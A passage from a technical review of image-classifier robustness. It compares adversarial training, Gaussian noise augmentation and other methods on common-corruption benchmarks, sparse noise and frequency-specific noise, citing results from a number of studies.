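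Researchers have continued to find masking with other tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One of them, based on a compression model called Hyperprior, was a typical case of masking because attacks designed to get around masked gradients made its accuracy collapse. Two others, which produce more realistic reconstructions, lost little accuracy under the same kind of attack. Against one of these, PGD with the true gradient was usually the best attack or close to it, although an attack with an approximate gradient sometimes did better at a budget of 16/255.

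Gradient masking also occurs in models that were not designed as defences. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers that read the marks on voting ballots. Two of the networks, a simple convolutional one and a ResNet-20, produced gradients of zero. On a third, a VGG-16, AutoAttack's version of PGD did not always do better with a larger budget. The trained networks were often so confident that their probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, and rounding had reduced the gradients to zero. A modified version of AutoAttack's loss solved the problem. The original loss would not have worked in any case, because it needs a third-highest logit and the ballot classifiers have only two classes.

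*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, adds two widely used methods to the list. Researchers found that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, had seemed more robust than it was because of masking that appears under certain training settings. Others found that evaluations of diffusion purification, which cleans an image with a generative model, had computed the wrong gradients. They released a tool, DiffBreak, that computes the right ones. According to the review, no single procedure yet covers fixed models, randomised models, models with several types of input and AI agents.

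AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every defence with AutoAttack but also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has achieved by other means.

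## Experiments on models trained against attacks or against noise

Adversarial training makes a network more robust to attacks, and Gaussian data augmentation makes it more accurate on noisy images. If decision boundaries were flat, each method should also help against the other disturbance, because both have to move the boundary away from the images. Researchers have checked this by training several versions of one network and testing each against both attacks and noise. The results depend on the type of corruption, the strength of the training attack and the data.

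### The common-corruption benchmarks

Most of these experiments use test sets from Hendrycks and Dietterich. To make ImageNet-C, they applied 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every image. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the random arrival of light particles) and impulse noise.
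- Blur: poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion and zooming.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a classifier on one corruption by adding up its error rates at the five severities and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error. A ResNet-50 scored 76.7% on ImageNet-C, where AlexNet scores 100% by definition. But the ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors on clean images (23.9%, compared with 43.5%). It scored 105% on a relative version of the measure, which subtracts each network's clean error rate before dividing, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's. Many later studies average accuracy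 over all corruptions and severities instead.

Any such average depends on which corruptions it includes. Only three of the 15 in ImageNet-C are noise, and none removes a channel. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, object that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotations, shifts or hidden areas.

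Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions, but Gaussian data augmentation trains on one of them. Leaving Gaussian noise out of the score only partly fixes this, because training on one kind of noise usually improves robustness to other kinds.

### Noise training and attack training compared

Ford and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison on ImageNet between an ordinary Inception v3 network and one they trained with Gaussian noise. They drew a new σ between 0 and 0.4 for each image. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities.

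| ImageNet corruption | Ordinary training | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Average of 11 corruptions, without Gaussian noise | 45.0% | 52.6% |

Shot and impulse noise account for about two thirds of the gain in the average. Over the other nine corruptions, accuracy rose only from 46.4% to 49.4%. (Ford and colleagues applied these corruptions in memory. The published image files are compressed, and the gain on them was smaller.)

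On CIFAR-10 they could also include an adversarially trained network, the one that Mądry and colleagues had released.

| CIFAR-10 corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Trained on noise, σ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
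| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Contrast, highest severity only | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Average of the 12 that are not noise | 80.7% | 81.8% | 79.4% |

The average over 15 corruptions leaves out Gaussian noise and frost and includes two spare corruptions from the benchmark, speckle noise and Gaussian blur. Both kinds of training raised the average by nearly five points. The noise-trained network's whole gain came from the noise corruptions, and its accuracy on everything else fell slightly. Adversarial training did better than noise training on all five kinds of blur, but better than ordinary training on only three.

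The losses on fog and contrast are large and grow with severity. The adversarially trained network was 8 points behind the ordinary one at the mildest contrast reduction and 30 points behind at the most severe, where the noise-trained network was less than 10 points above random guessing. Ford and colleagues left the explanation to future work. One plausible explanation is that lowering the contrast pulls every pixel towards the average of the picture, so the object becomes a faint pattern. Both kinds of training teach a network to disregard faint patterns, because noise or an attacker could have put them there, so the network may disregard the object too.

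### The strength of the training attack

Other researchers had reported that adversarial training doesn't improve robustness to common corruptions, or even reduces it. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced much of the disagreement to the perturbation budget used in training. Earlier studies had mostly tested publicly available robust models, whose designers had chosen large budgets to resist attacks.

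Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of L∞ budgets. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of about 74.6% on CIFAR-10-C. A training budget of 1/255 raised it to 82.7%, but the usual budget of 8/255 gave only 73.8%. Large budgets also lower accuracy on clean images, and that loss carries over to corrupted ones. (Ford and colleagues had found a gain with a network trained at 8/255, but they used a much larger network and different training settings.)

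The network that was most accurate under corruption was therefore not the best protected against attacks. According to Kireev and colleagues, adversarial robustness doesn't extend far beyond the largest perturbation used in training, so a network trained at 1/255 should do poorly against an attack at 8/255.

Their best L2 budget on CIFAR-10 was only 0.1, while common corruptions typically have L2 norms at least ten times as large. Such a small budget can still matter. By the half-space formula, moving a flat boundary from a distance of 0.1 to 0.2 would cut the error rate in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 from 16% to 2.3%.

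The next table compares accuracy on clean and corrupted images for CIFAR-10 and for 100 ImageNet classes. Kireev and colleagues searched for the best strength of each method. AugMix mixes several simple edits of each training image and uses no attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
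| L∞ attacks | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| L2 attacks | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% | 52.3% |

On CIFAR-10, training on L2 attacks raised average accuracy on each of the four groups of corruptions, while training on Gaussian noise lowered it on the weather and digital groups. On the larger ImageNet images, adversarial training improved accuracy by less than one point. AugMix did better than adversarial training on both data sets. Accuracy on fog and contrast fell under every method in this comparison of simple baselines, as Ford and colleagues had found.

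Adding noise to only half of the training images makes a surprising difference. In 3,072 dimensions, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 nearly always has a length close to 2.8. A network trained only on images with this noise learns to classify them correctly at that distance from the clean image, but its training doesn't control what happens at smaller distances. Kireev and colleagues found that the loss of such a network was lowest at almost exactly the training σ and higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the attack can choose any point inside the budget. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that adding noise to just 5% of the training images was enough to reduce the loss on noisy CIFAR-10 images substantially, while training on large shares of images with σ = 0.5 made the network worse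 on clean ones.

A defence that fails against attacks can still help with random changes. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar outputs for a clean image and an attacked copy of it. Other researchers soon broke this defence, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it made a ResNet-50 change its label 41% less often under small random changes to the picture, such as noise, blur or tilting. This fits the finding that a little adversarial training can help with random disturbances.

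### When gains and losses cancel

Laugros and colleagues concluded that robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness to common perturbations are independent. They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet pictures into five groups (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish) and tested them on ten common perturbations. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on perturbed images by its accuracy on clean ones. An ordinary network and one trained on PGD attacks both averaged 0.85 over the ten perturbations.

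The averages are equal, but PGD training greatly changed the scores for individual perturbations. It raised the score for Gaussian noise from 0.81 to 0.95 and for blur from 0.78 to 0.94. It lowered the score for reduced contrast from 0.87 to 0.75, for changes in brightness from 0.94 to 0.87, and for shifted pictures from 0.89 to 0.81. These effects happened to cancel over this list. The same network would have shown a gain on a list with more noise and blur, such as ImageNet-C. The scores are also divided by clean accuracy, which removes any loss on clean images from the comparison.

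Laugros and colleagues found that training on the ten perturbations had almost no effect on robustness to attacks. A network trained on all ten had an average score of 0.97 on them but scored 0.01 under PGD with full access to the network. Under the same attack, the ordinary network scored 0.00 and the PGD-trained one scored 0.42.

Ford and colleagues had found that training on Gaussian noise does improve robustness to small attacks, although less than adversarial training does. The two findings are compatible if noise training moves the boundary only a short way. For about 40% of test images, a CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.1 still misclassified at least one in a thousand copies with that noise added. If the boundary is flat, each of those images has an error within an L2 distance of 0.31. An L∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 can move an image up to 1.74, so the network may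 well resist a weak attack and still fail completely against a standard one. For the nearest error to be 1.74 away, noise training would have to reduce the error rate at σ = 0.1 to less than 1 in 10⁶⁷.

Networks are very far from such error rates, even when they fit noisy training images almost perfectly. With noise of σ = 0.15, Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

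Training against one kind of attack can also leave a network vulnerable to another. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained on L2 attacks correctly classified 84% of images under an L2 attack, 29% under an attack on individual pixels and 7.6% under an L∞ attack. Adding a training penalty based on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 raised the last two figures only to about 32% and 17% at best.

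### The MNIST exception

Adversarial training usually makes models more robust to noise on CIFAR-10, but it can make them less robust on MNIST. The best-studied case is the L∞-trained model of Mądry and colleagues, which did badly under Gaussian and pepper noise in Ford and colleagues' tests. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) compares this model with several other classifiers. These include an ordinary convolutional network and a similar network that first turns each pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is below 0.5. Another, which the paper introduces, learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model best fits the image.

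They used Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise as baselines, increasing the strength until the label changed. They also introduced the Pointwise Attack, which starts from an image that the model misclassifies because of salt-and-pepper noise. The attack restores each changed pixel to its original value if the model still misclassifies the image, and stops when it can't restore any more. It uses only the model's labels. The table shows the median size of the smallest perturbation found.

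| Test | Ordinary network | Black-or-white inputs | L∞-trained network | Model for each digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (L2) | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 10.9 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (pixels) | 44 | 44 | 13.5 | 182.5 |
| Pointwise Attack (pixels) | 9 | 11 | 4 | 22 |
| Best L2 attack | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Best L∞ attack | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

Adversarial training with L∞ attacks made the smallest L∞ perturbation that fooled the network about four times as large, but it also made the network more vulnerable to salt-and-pepper noise, a weakness that the L∞ attacks couldn't reveal. To fool the L∞-trained network on half of the images, the noise had to change 13.5 of the 784 pixels, compared with 44 for the ordinary network. When the noise could change at most 12 pixels, accuracy was 56% for the L∞-trained network and 91% for the ordinary one. The Pointwise Attack needed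 to change far fewer pixels than the noise did for both networks, but it confirmed that the L∞-trained network was less robust to this kind of change.

The network with a separate model for each digit was the most robust to both kinds of noise, but it had only 8% accuracy under L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3, compared with 88% for the L∞-trained network.

For Gaussian noise, Schott and colleagues found hardly any difference between the ordinary and L∞-trained networks, whereas Ford and colleagues found a gap of almost 19 points at σ = 0.3. The two studies used different ordinary networks and different tests. Ford and colleagues counted errors at one fixed noise strength, while Schott and colleagues searched for the weakest noise that caused an error.

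Ford and colleagues also tested two other random changes on MNIST. The L∞-trained model was again worse on Gaussian noise confined to the 100 directions in which the digits vary most, with 47.1% accuracy compared with 63.3%. It was better on images distorted by smooth, random pixel shifts, with 93.2% compared with 89.5%. The MNIST exception therefore does not extend to all random changes.

### Why training for small changes can leave single pixels exposed

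The L∞-trained network seems to compare each pixel with a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 doesn't move them across a threshold near 0.5. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a black pixel fully white, which crosses any threshold, so thresholding gives no protection against it.

That explains why adversarial training didn't help with salt-and-pepper noise, but not why it hurt. In Schott and colleagues' results, the network with black-or-white inputs also applies a threshold and has the same median L∞ distance as the L∞-trained network, but it withstood salt-and-pepper noise as well as the ordinary network did. The L∞-trained network must therefore have some other weakness.

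Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) offer a possible reason in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, using the simpler case of a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten threes from sevens. For a linear model, FGSM gives the worst L∞ perturbation of size ε, which moves the score towards an error by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training on FGSM examples therefore pushes that sum down. Penalizing the sum tends to set many weights to zero, so the score depends on only a few inputs.

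Two models can be equally robust to L∞ attacks but differ greatly in their robustness to noise and to changes in a few pixels. Suppose one linear classifier has 500 weights of size 0.02 and another has 20 weights of size 0.5, with all other weights at zero, so the sizes sum to 10 in each. If both give an image a score of 3, an L∞ attack with ε = 0.25 lowers both scores to 0.5, and neither classifier makes an error. If an attacker can instead change single pixels by their full range, bringing the score to zero takes 150 pixels for the first classifier and six for the second. Independent random noise moves a linear score in proportion to the Euclidean length of the weights, which is 0.45 for the first classifier and 2.24 for the second, so it affects the second five times as much.

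Galloway and colleagues saw this when they turned white the pixels at the largest positive and negative weights. Changing about 20 pixels reduced the FGSM-trained classifier's accuracy to chance. The ordinary classifier withstood the same test but failed under FGSM. The researchers compare these changes to dead pixels in a camera, although real dead pixels would not usually be in the worst positions. Neither study shows whether the deep MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues concentrates its weight in the same way.

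Raising the L∞ budget until it includes salt-and-pepper noise isn't a solution. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) measured many corruptions and found that a good number of harmless ones are as large in L∞ as changes that alter what the picture shows. Any budget small enough to exclude those changes also excludes some harmless corruptions.

Developers can instead train on the worst cases of the corruption they expect. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares training methods for recognising traffic signs in bad weather. Training on the most harmful version of each image, found by searching a model of the weather, gave the best results overall. Training on random weather from the same kind of model came close, with no statistically significant drop in performance at the highest severity, and needed much less computation.

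### Swapped pixels on CIFAR-10

Galloway and colleagues also tested deep networks on CIFAR-10 by swapping the values at randomly chosen positions in each image, separately in each colour channel. The image keeps the same set of values, but many positions change by far more than 8/255.

With 26% of the values swapped in CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary wide ResNet classified 15.4% of them correctly, and the adversarially trained version of the same network classified 31.7% correctly. L∞ training therefore roughly doubled accuracy under a disturbance that it did not include, unlike on MNIST. The results may differ because CIFAR-10 pixels take the whole range of brightness values, so a network can't remove small changes with a simple threshold as it can on MNIST.

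A four-layer network with 0.4% as many weights as the wide ResNet did better than both when 26% of values were swapped, classifying 63.1% of the images correctly. Galloway and colleagues trained it with both PGD examples and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It overtook the ordinary wide network only once about 5% of values were swapped, and the adversarially trained one only at about 11%.

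The twofold lead in accuracy under heavy random swapping nearly disappeared when an attack chose the values. Galloway and colleagues used a gradient-based attack that selects pairs of values and sets them to the maximum. When it could change up to 5% of the values, it reached its target label in 89% of attempts on the adversarially trained wide network and 88% of attempts on the small one. They used only 10 images at this setting, each with nine target labels, so small differences mean little, but there was clearly no comparable lead against the attack.

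### Do both tests rank models alike?

Developers often choose among existing models, so they need to know whether a model that does well in one test also does well in the other. The largest recent comparison is *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated 326 ImageNet models. It measured adversarial robustness with FGSM and PGD, and corruption robustness with ImageNet-C, dividing each score by clean accuracy.

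Training on a larger data set improved corruption robustness for both convolutional networks and transformers, but lowered the adversarial robustness of transformers. Adversarial training improved robustness to attacks and to unusual kinds of images, such as sketches, but Hesse and colleagues do not list corruption robustness among its benefits. For models of this size and variety, corruption robustness is therefore a poor proxy for adversarial robustness, and vice versa.

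*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* compares four small models on seven sets of medical images, with 50 training images per class and five training runs per model on each set. None of the models was trained against attacks or noise. ZACH-ViT and Minimal-ViT are transformers, and ABMIL and TransMIL combine information from separate parts of an image. The table shows each model's average rank over the seven sets, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

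| Model | Clean | Corruptions | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | 1.57 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| TransMIL | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| ABMIL | 3.29 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimal-ViT | 3.43 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 2.86 |

The models ranked in the same order under corruptions as on clean images, but under PGD the order changed and ABMIL moved from third place to first. The same model came first under both corruptions and PGD on only two of the seven datasets, those of breast and skin images. On the abdominal organ dataset, ABMIL scored lowest of the four models under corruptions and highest under PGD.

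The PGD ranking is weak evidence, though, because every model largely failed under that attack. On the two datasets with two classes, where guessing would score 0.5, no model scored above 0.31. On the skin images, the best two models scored 0.074 and 0.073, with standard deviations between training runs of 0.015 and 0.026. Much of the ranking could therefore be chance. The reported scores average over four attack budgets up to 8/255, and smaller budgets would have separated the models better.

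The choice of score also affects whether the two tests agree. If each result is divided by the model's own clean score, ABMIL comes first in both tests, keeping 96% of its clean performance under corruptions and 30% under PGD, compared with 92% and 18% for ZACH-ViT. But a high ratio doesn't require an accurate model, since one that gave every image the same label would keep 100% in both tests. ABMIL started from a lower clean score on most of the sets. On blood cells it scored 0.23, compared with 0.63 for TransMIL.

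## Experiments that change the pattern of the noise

According to the flat-boundary theory, independent noise of a given L2 length does about as much damage when it is concentrated on a few values as when it is spread over all of them. Correlated noise of the same length can do far more damage or none, depending on how its pattern aligns with the model's gradient. To test these predictions, an experimenter has to change the pattern of the noise while keeping its length fixed. Few studies do this exactly, but several report figures that can be used to correct for differences in length.

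### Dense and sparse noise

*HOLE* tested its two CIFAR-10 classifiers on three kinds of noise besides Gaussian and salt-and-pepper. Uniform noise adds an amount drawn evenly from a fixed range, speckle noise grows with the brightness of the pixel, and Poisson noise is also called shot noise.

| Noise | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| Uniform | 76.0% | 93.0% |
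| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 63.0% | 91.5% |
| Speckle | 59.0% | 94.5% |
| Poisson | 10.0% | 89.5% |
| Salt-and-pepper, 10% | 10.0% | 62.0% |

Each figure comes from only 200 test images, 20 per class. A score of 62% therefore has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and the transformer's scores under the other four noises are too close to rank with confidence. The ResNet's 10.0% is what a network would score on this test set by giving every image the same label. The ResNet also scored 10.0% under Poisson noise, which is not sparse, so noise does not have to be sparse to reduce its accuracy this far.

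The salt-and-pepper noise also had 1.6 times the length of the Gaussian noise on a mid-grey image, and the gap is wider on real photographs. If pixel values average about 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, salt-and-pepper noise at a 10% rate has a typical length of 9.8, about 1.8 times that of the Gaussian noise before clipping. A fair comparison would need Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.18, or a salt-and-pepper rate of about 3%.

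Even the stated σ may be misleading. *HOLE* also tested the transformer on the Gaussian-noise images of CIFAR-10-C, where it scored 88.7% at the mildest severity and 68.3% at the strongest. The benchmark's code sets σ to 0.04 and 0.10 at these two levels, so at a nominal σ of 0.10 the same model scored 68.3% in this experiment and 91.5% in the other. One possible explanation is that the other experiment added the noise after enlarging the image to the 224-pixel width the transformer expects. The grain would then be a seventh as wide relative to the object and much easier to average out. Until someone tests both noises at the same length and resolution, it is hard to say how much of the transformer's 30-point gap comes from sparseness.

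Schott and colleagues published MNIST results that allow a better comparison. For salt-and-pepper noise, they reported the smallest number of changed pixels that caused an error. Changing a pixel from black to white changes its value by 1, so noise that changes k pixels has an L2 length of at most √k. The table compares these lengths with those of the smallest Gaussian noise that caused an error.

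| MNIST network | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| Black-or-white inputs | 3.4 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Trained on L∞ attacks | 5.4 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Model for each digit | 10.9 | 13.5 | 1.2 |

If only the length of the noise mattered, every ratio would be close to 1. The ratios for the ordinary network and the one with a model for each digit are fairly close to 1, and both networks tolerate slightly more sparse noise than dense noise. The ratios for the other two networks are further from 1, one above and one below. Whether sparse noise is more harmful than dense noise of the same length therefore depends on the network.

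Franceschi and colleagues came closest to holding the amount of noise fixed. In their test with nearly white pixels, they scaled the noise to the same total for every image, so it was stronger and more concentrated in images with fewer white pixels. Only images with many white pixels needed more noise than the theory predicts, so concentrating the noise did not make it unusually harmful.

Their other test of sparse noise used random draws with a limited L1 norm, which are much less extreme than the isolated black and white specks of salt-and-pepper noise. Kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power, is a standard measure of how much rare large values dominate a distribution. It is 3 for Gaussian noise, about 6 for the L1 draws and 25 for salt-and-pepper noise that replaces 4% of the values in a mid-grey image. The theory's accuracy for the L1 draws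 therefore doesn't guarantee that it is as accurate for salt-and-pepper noise.

### How filters and normalisation layers respond to specks

Specks can affect a network differently from dense noise because a network does more than add up its inputs. The first layer of a convolutional network slides filters over the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a small window. A common next step, ReLU, replaces negative results with zero.

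A filter that detects isolated spots in one colour channel can give the centre pixel a weight of 1 and each of its eight neighbours a weight of −1/8, so that its output on uniform grey is 0. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 and salt-and-pepper noise at the matching rate of 4% both give this output a standard deviation of 0.106. But Gaussian noise changes almost every output slightly, and only about two in a million by more than 0.5. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves 69% of the outputs at exactly zero and changes 4% of them, those centred on a speck, by about 0.5.

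Which noise does more harm depends on how strong a response must be before later layers react to it. If they react to anything above 0.1, Gaussian noise sets off false responses at 17% of positions and salt-and-pepper noise at 3%. If they react only above 0.3, those rates fall to 0.2% and 2%. Salt-and-pepper noise may therefore do more harm than Gaussian noise to a network that has learned to ignore weak responses. But thresholds can't explain every result. The MNIST network with black-or-white inputs applies a very sharp threshold to every pixel, yet it tolerated salt-and-pepper noise better, relative to Gaussian noise, than any of the other networks.

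Pooling can spread the influence of specks. A ResNet-50 applies max pooling after its first filters, keeping only the largest response in each 3×3 window. If 4% of positions hold a speck and half the specks are white, about one window in six contains at least one response to a white speck, and the layer is likely to pass that response on.

Normalisation layers keep the responses inside a network on a steady scale, and the two common types treat extreme values differently. Batch normalisation, which ResNets use, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both stored during training. These numbers don't change when the test image is noisy. If the stored standard deviation is 0.1 and a speck moves a response by 0.5, the next layer receives a shift of 5 standard deviations, which may be far outside the range it received in training.

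Layer normalisation, which vision transformers use, computes a new mean and standard deviation from the responses at each position in the image. An extreme response raises the standard deviation, so the layer scales back that response along with all the others at that position, including the useful ones. Limiting extreme responses in this way may be one reason the transformer in *HOLE* lost less accuracy than the ResNet. But the transformer also had more than three times as many weights and had been pretrained on a very large collection of photographs, and the experiment did not separate these factors.

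### Training on one noise and testing on another

Training on noisy images can remove nearly all of a network's weakness to salt-and-pepper noise. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with noise in 0% to 100% of the training images, repeating each setting ten times. Networks trained only on clean images scored about 25% when salt-and-pepper noise replaced 20% of the pixels. Adding the noise to 10% to 20% of the training images raised this to about 91%, and accuracy on clean images stayed between about 91% and 92%.

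At the strongest settings, networks trained and tested on salt-and-pepper noise did better than networks trained and tested on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. The amounts of noise were not equal, because the experimenters matched them roughly by eye, and the Gaussian noise vector was about twice as long before clipping. The two noises also differ in kind. When 20% of the pixels are specks, the other 80% are unchanged, and the specks are easy to recognise because they are fully black or white. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, removes most of them, and a network can learn to do something similar. Gaussian noise changes every pixel, and at σ = 0.5 it varies about twice as much as the brightness of a typical photograph.

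A network that has learned to discard specks may have learned nothing about other noise. The ResNet-18 study tested each network only on the kind of noise it had trained on, so it can't show whether this happens. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) also tested networks on unfamiliar noise. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing would score 6.25%. They then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for each of several distortions, choosing the strength at random for each image. Salt-and-pepper noise affected up to 95% of pixels.

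Networks trained on uniform noise did better than people on images with uniform noise. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance level on images with uniform noise, although the two types of noise look much alike to people. Training on uniform noise did not make networks robust to salt-and-pepper noise either.

The people in these experiments had no such training. In nearly 83,000 trials, observers saw each image for a fifth of a second and picked one of the 16 categories. They were more accurate than three standard networks on most distortions, and much more accurate on uniform noise. The networks' errors were also unevenly spread across the categories. Under strong uniform noise, a ResNet-152 labelled almost every image "bottle". Geirhos and colleagues had no formal human data for salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that people would do about as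 well on it as on uniform noise.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ford and colleagues, whose training on Gaussian noise raised ImageNet accuracy under impulse noise from 38.0% to 66.4%. Several differences could explain this. Ford and colleagues tested rates of up to 27%, far below the highest rates that Geirhos and colleagues used. Geirhos and colleagues also converted images to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, so a network trained without those steps faced other changes besides the new noise. They conclude that training on one noise doesn't guarantee robustness to another, which still allows partial gains. The direction of transfer may matter too. Averaging over neighbouring pixels reduces Gaussian noise and dilutes the specks of impulse noise, but discarding black and white pixels does nothing against Gaussian noise.

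An evaluator who trains a network on one kind of random noise and reports its robustness to "noise" should therefore also test it on at least one kind it has not seen.

### Noise confined to some frequencies

Independent noise changes each pixel separately from its neighbours, whatever the noise's distribution. The next group of experiments varies how the noise is correlated across the image. They usually use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail.

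Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured a network's sensitivity to one wave at a time:

1. Choose a frequency and direction, and make an image U that contains only that wave, scaled to an L2 length of 1.
2. Multiply U by a fixed length v and by a random sign, plus or minus, separately for each colour channel.
3. Add the result to many test images and record the network's error rate.
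4. Repeat for every frequency, and plot the error rates on a grid with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

The plot is a Fourier heat map. Every wave has the same L2 norm, so differences across the map come from the pattern alone. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used a norm of v = 4 in each colour channel, or 6.9 across all three, which is a little more than the norm of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1.

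An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on Gaussian noise or on adversarial attacks made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the lowest ones. A second test used random noise from a band of frequencies, always scaled to a length of 8. When the band contained only a 3×3 block of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two. When the band contained high frequencies, the ordinary network did much worse than the other two.

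This helps explain why Ford and colleagues found that both kinds of training reduced accuracy on fog and low contrast. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so it obscures fine detail first. According to Yin and colleagues, a network trained on noise learns to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb. They produced a similar trade-off without noise by putting a filter that removed high frequencies in front of the network. Accuracy improved on noise and blur and fell on fog and contrast.

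Adversarial perturbations for an ordinary network had more of their energy at high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted that energy towards low frequencies.

Matching the frequencies of a corruption is not enough to prepare a network for it, however. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly fog changes each frequency in CIFAR-10 images and built random noise with the same typical strength at every frequency. Training on this "fog noise" made a network more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate in fog:

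| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Trained on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

A likely reason is that fog fades the photograph as well as adding to it, so the change depends on the image. Unlike the added random noise, this change doesn't average to zero over many draws.

### High-frequency noise compared with PGD

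If attacks on ordinary networks rely on fine detail, a network that resists fine-grained noise might also resist attacks. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) provides data for checking this, although it was written to study what an ImageNet classifier picks up when it is trained partly to imitate a second network. That second network had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness.

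They compared it with several other versions of the same ResNet-34. One was trained with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) added to half of its images, and another was trained on PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255. A third was also trained on photographs redrawn in the style of paintings, and a fourth had a teacher model that received only edge drawings.

For the noise test, they filtered Gaussian noise to a narrow band of frequencies and added it to the image. For the attack, they ran 10 steps of PGD from one random start, with L∞ budgets of up to 1/255. They report the area under each network's accuracy curve. The last column of the table shows this area converted to an average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 1/255.

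| Training | Clean | Highest-frequency noise | PGD, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 44.3% | 16% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4% | 58.2% | 29% |
| PGD attacks | 66.0% | 64.5% | 61% |
| Painted styles added | 72.2% | 61.8% | 17% |
| Edge-drawing teacher | 71.1% | 35.6% | 19% |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 57.5% | 23% |

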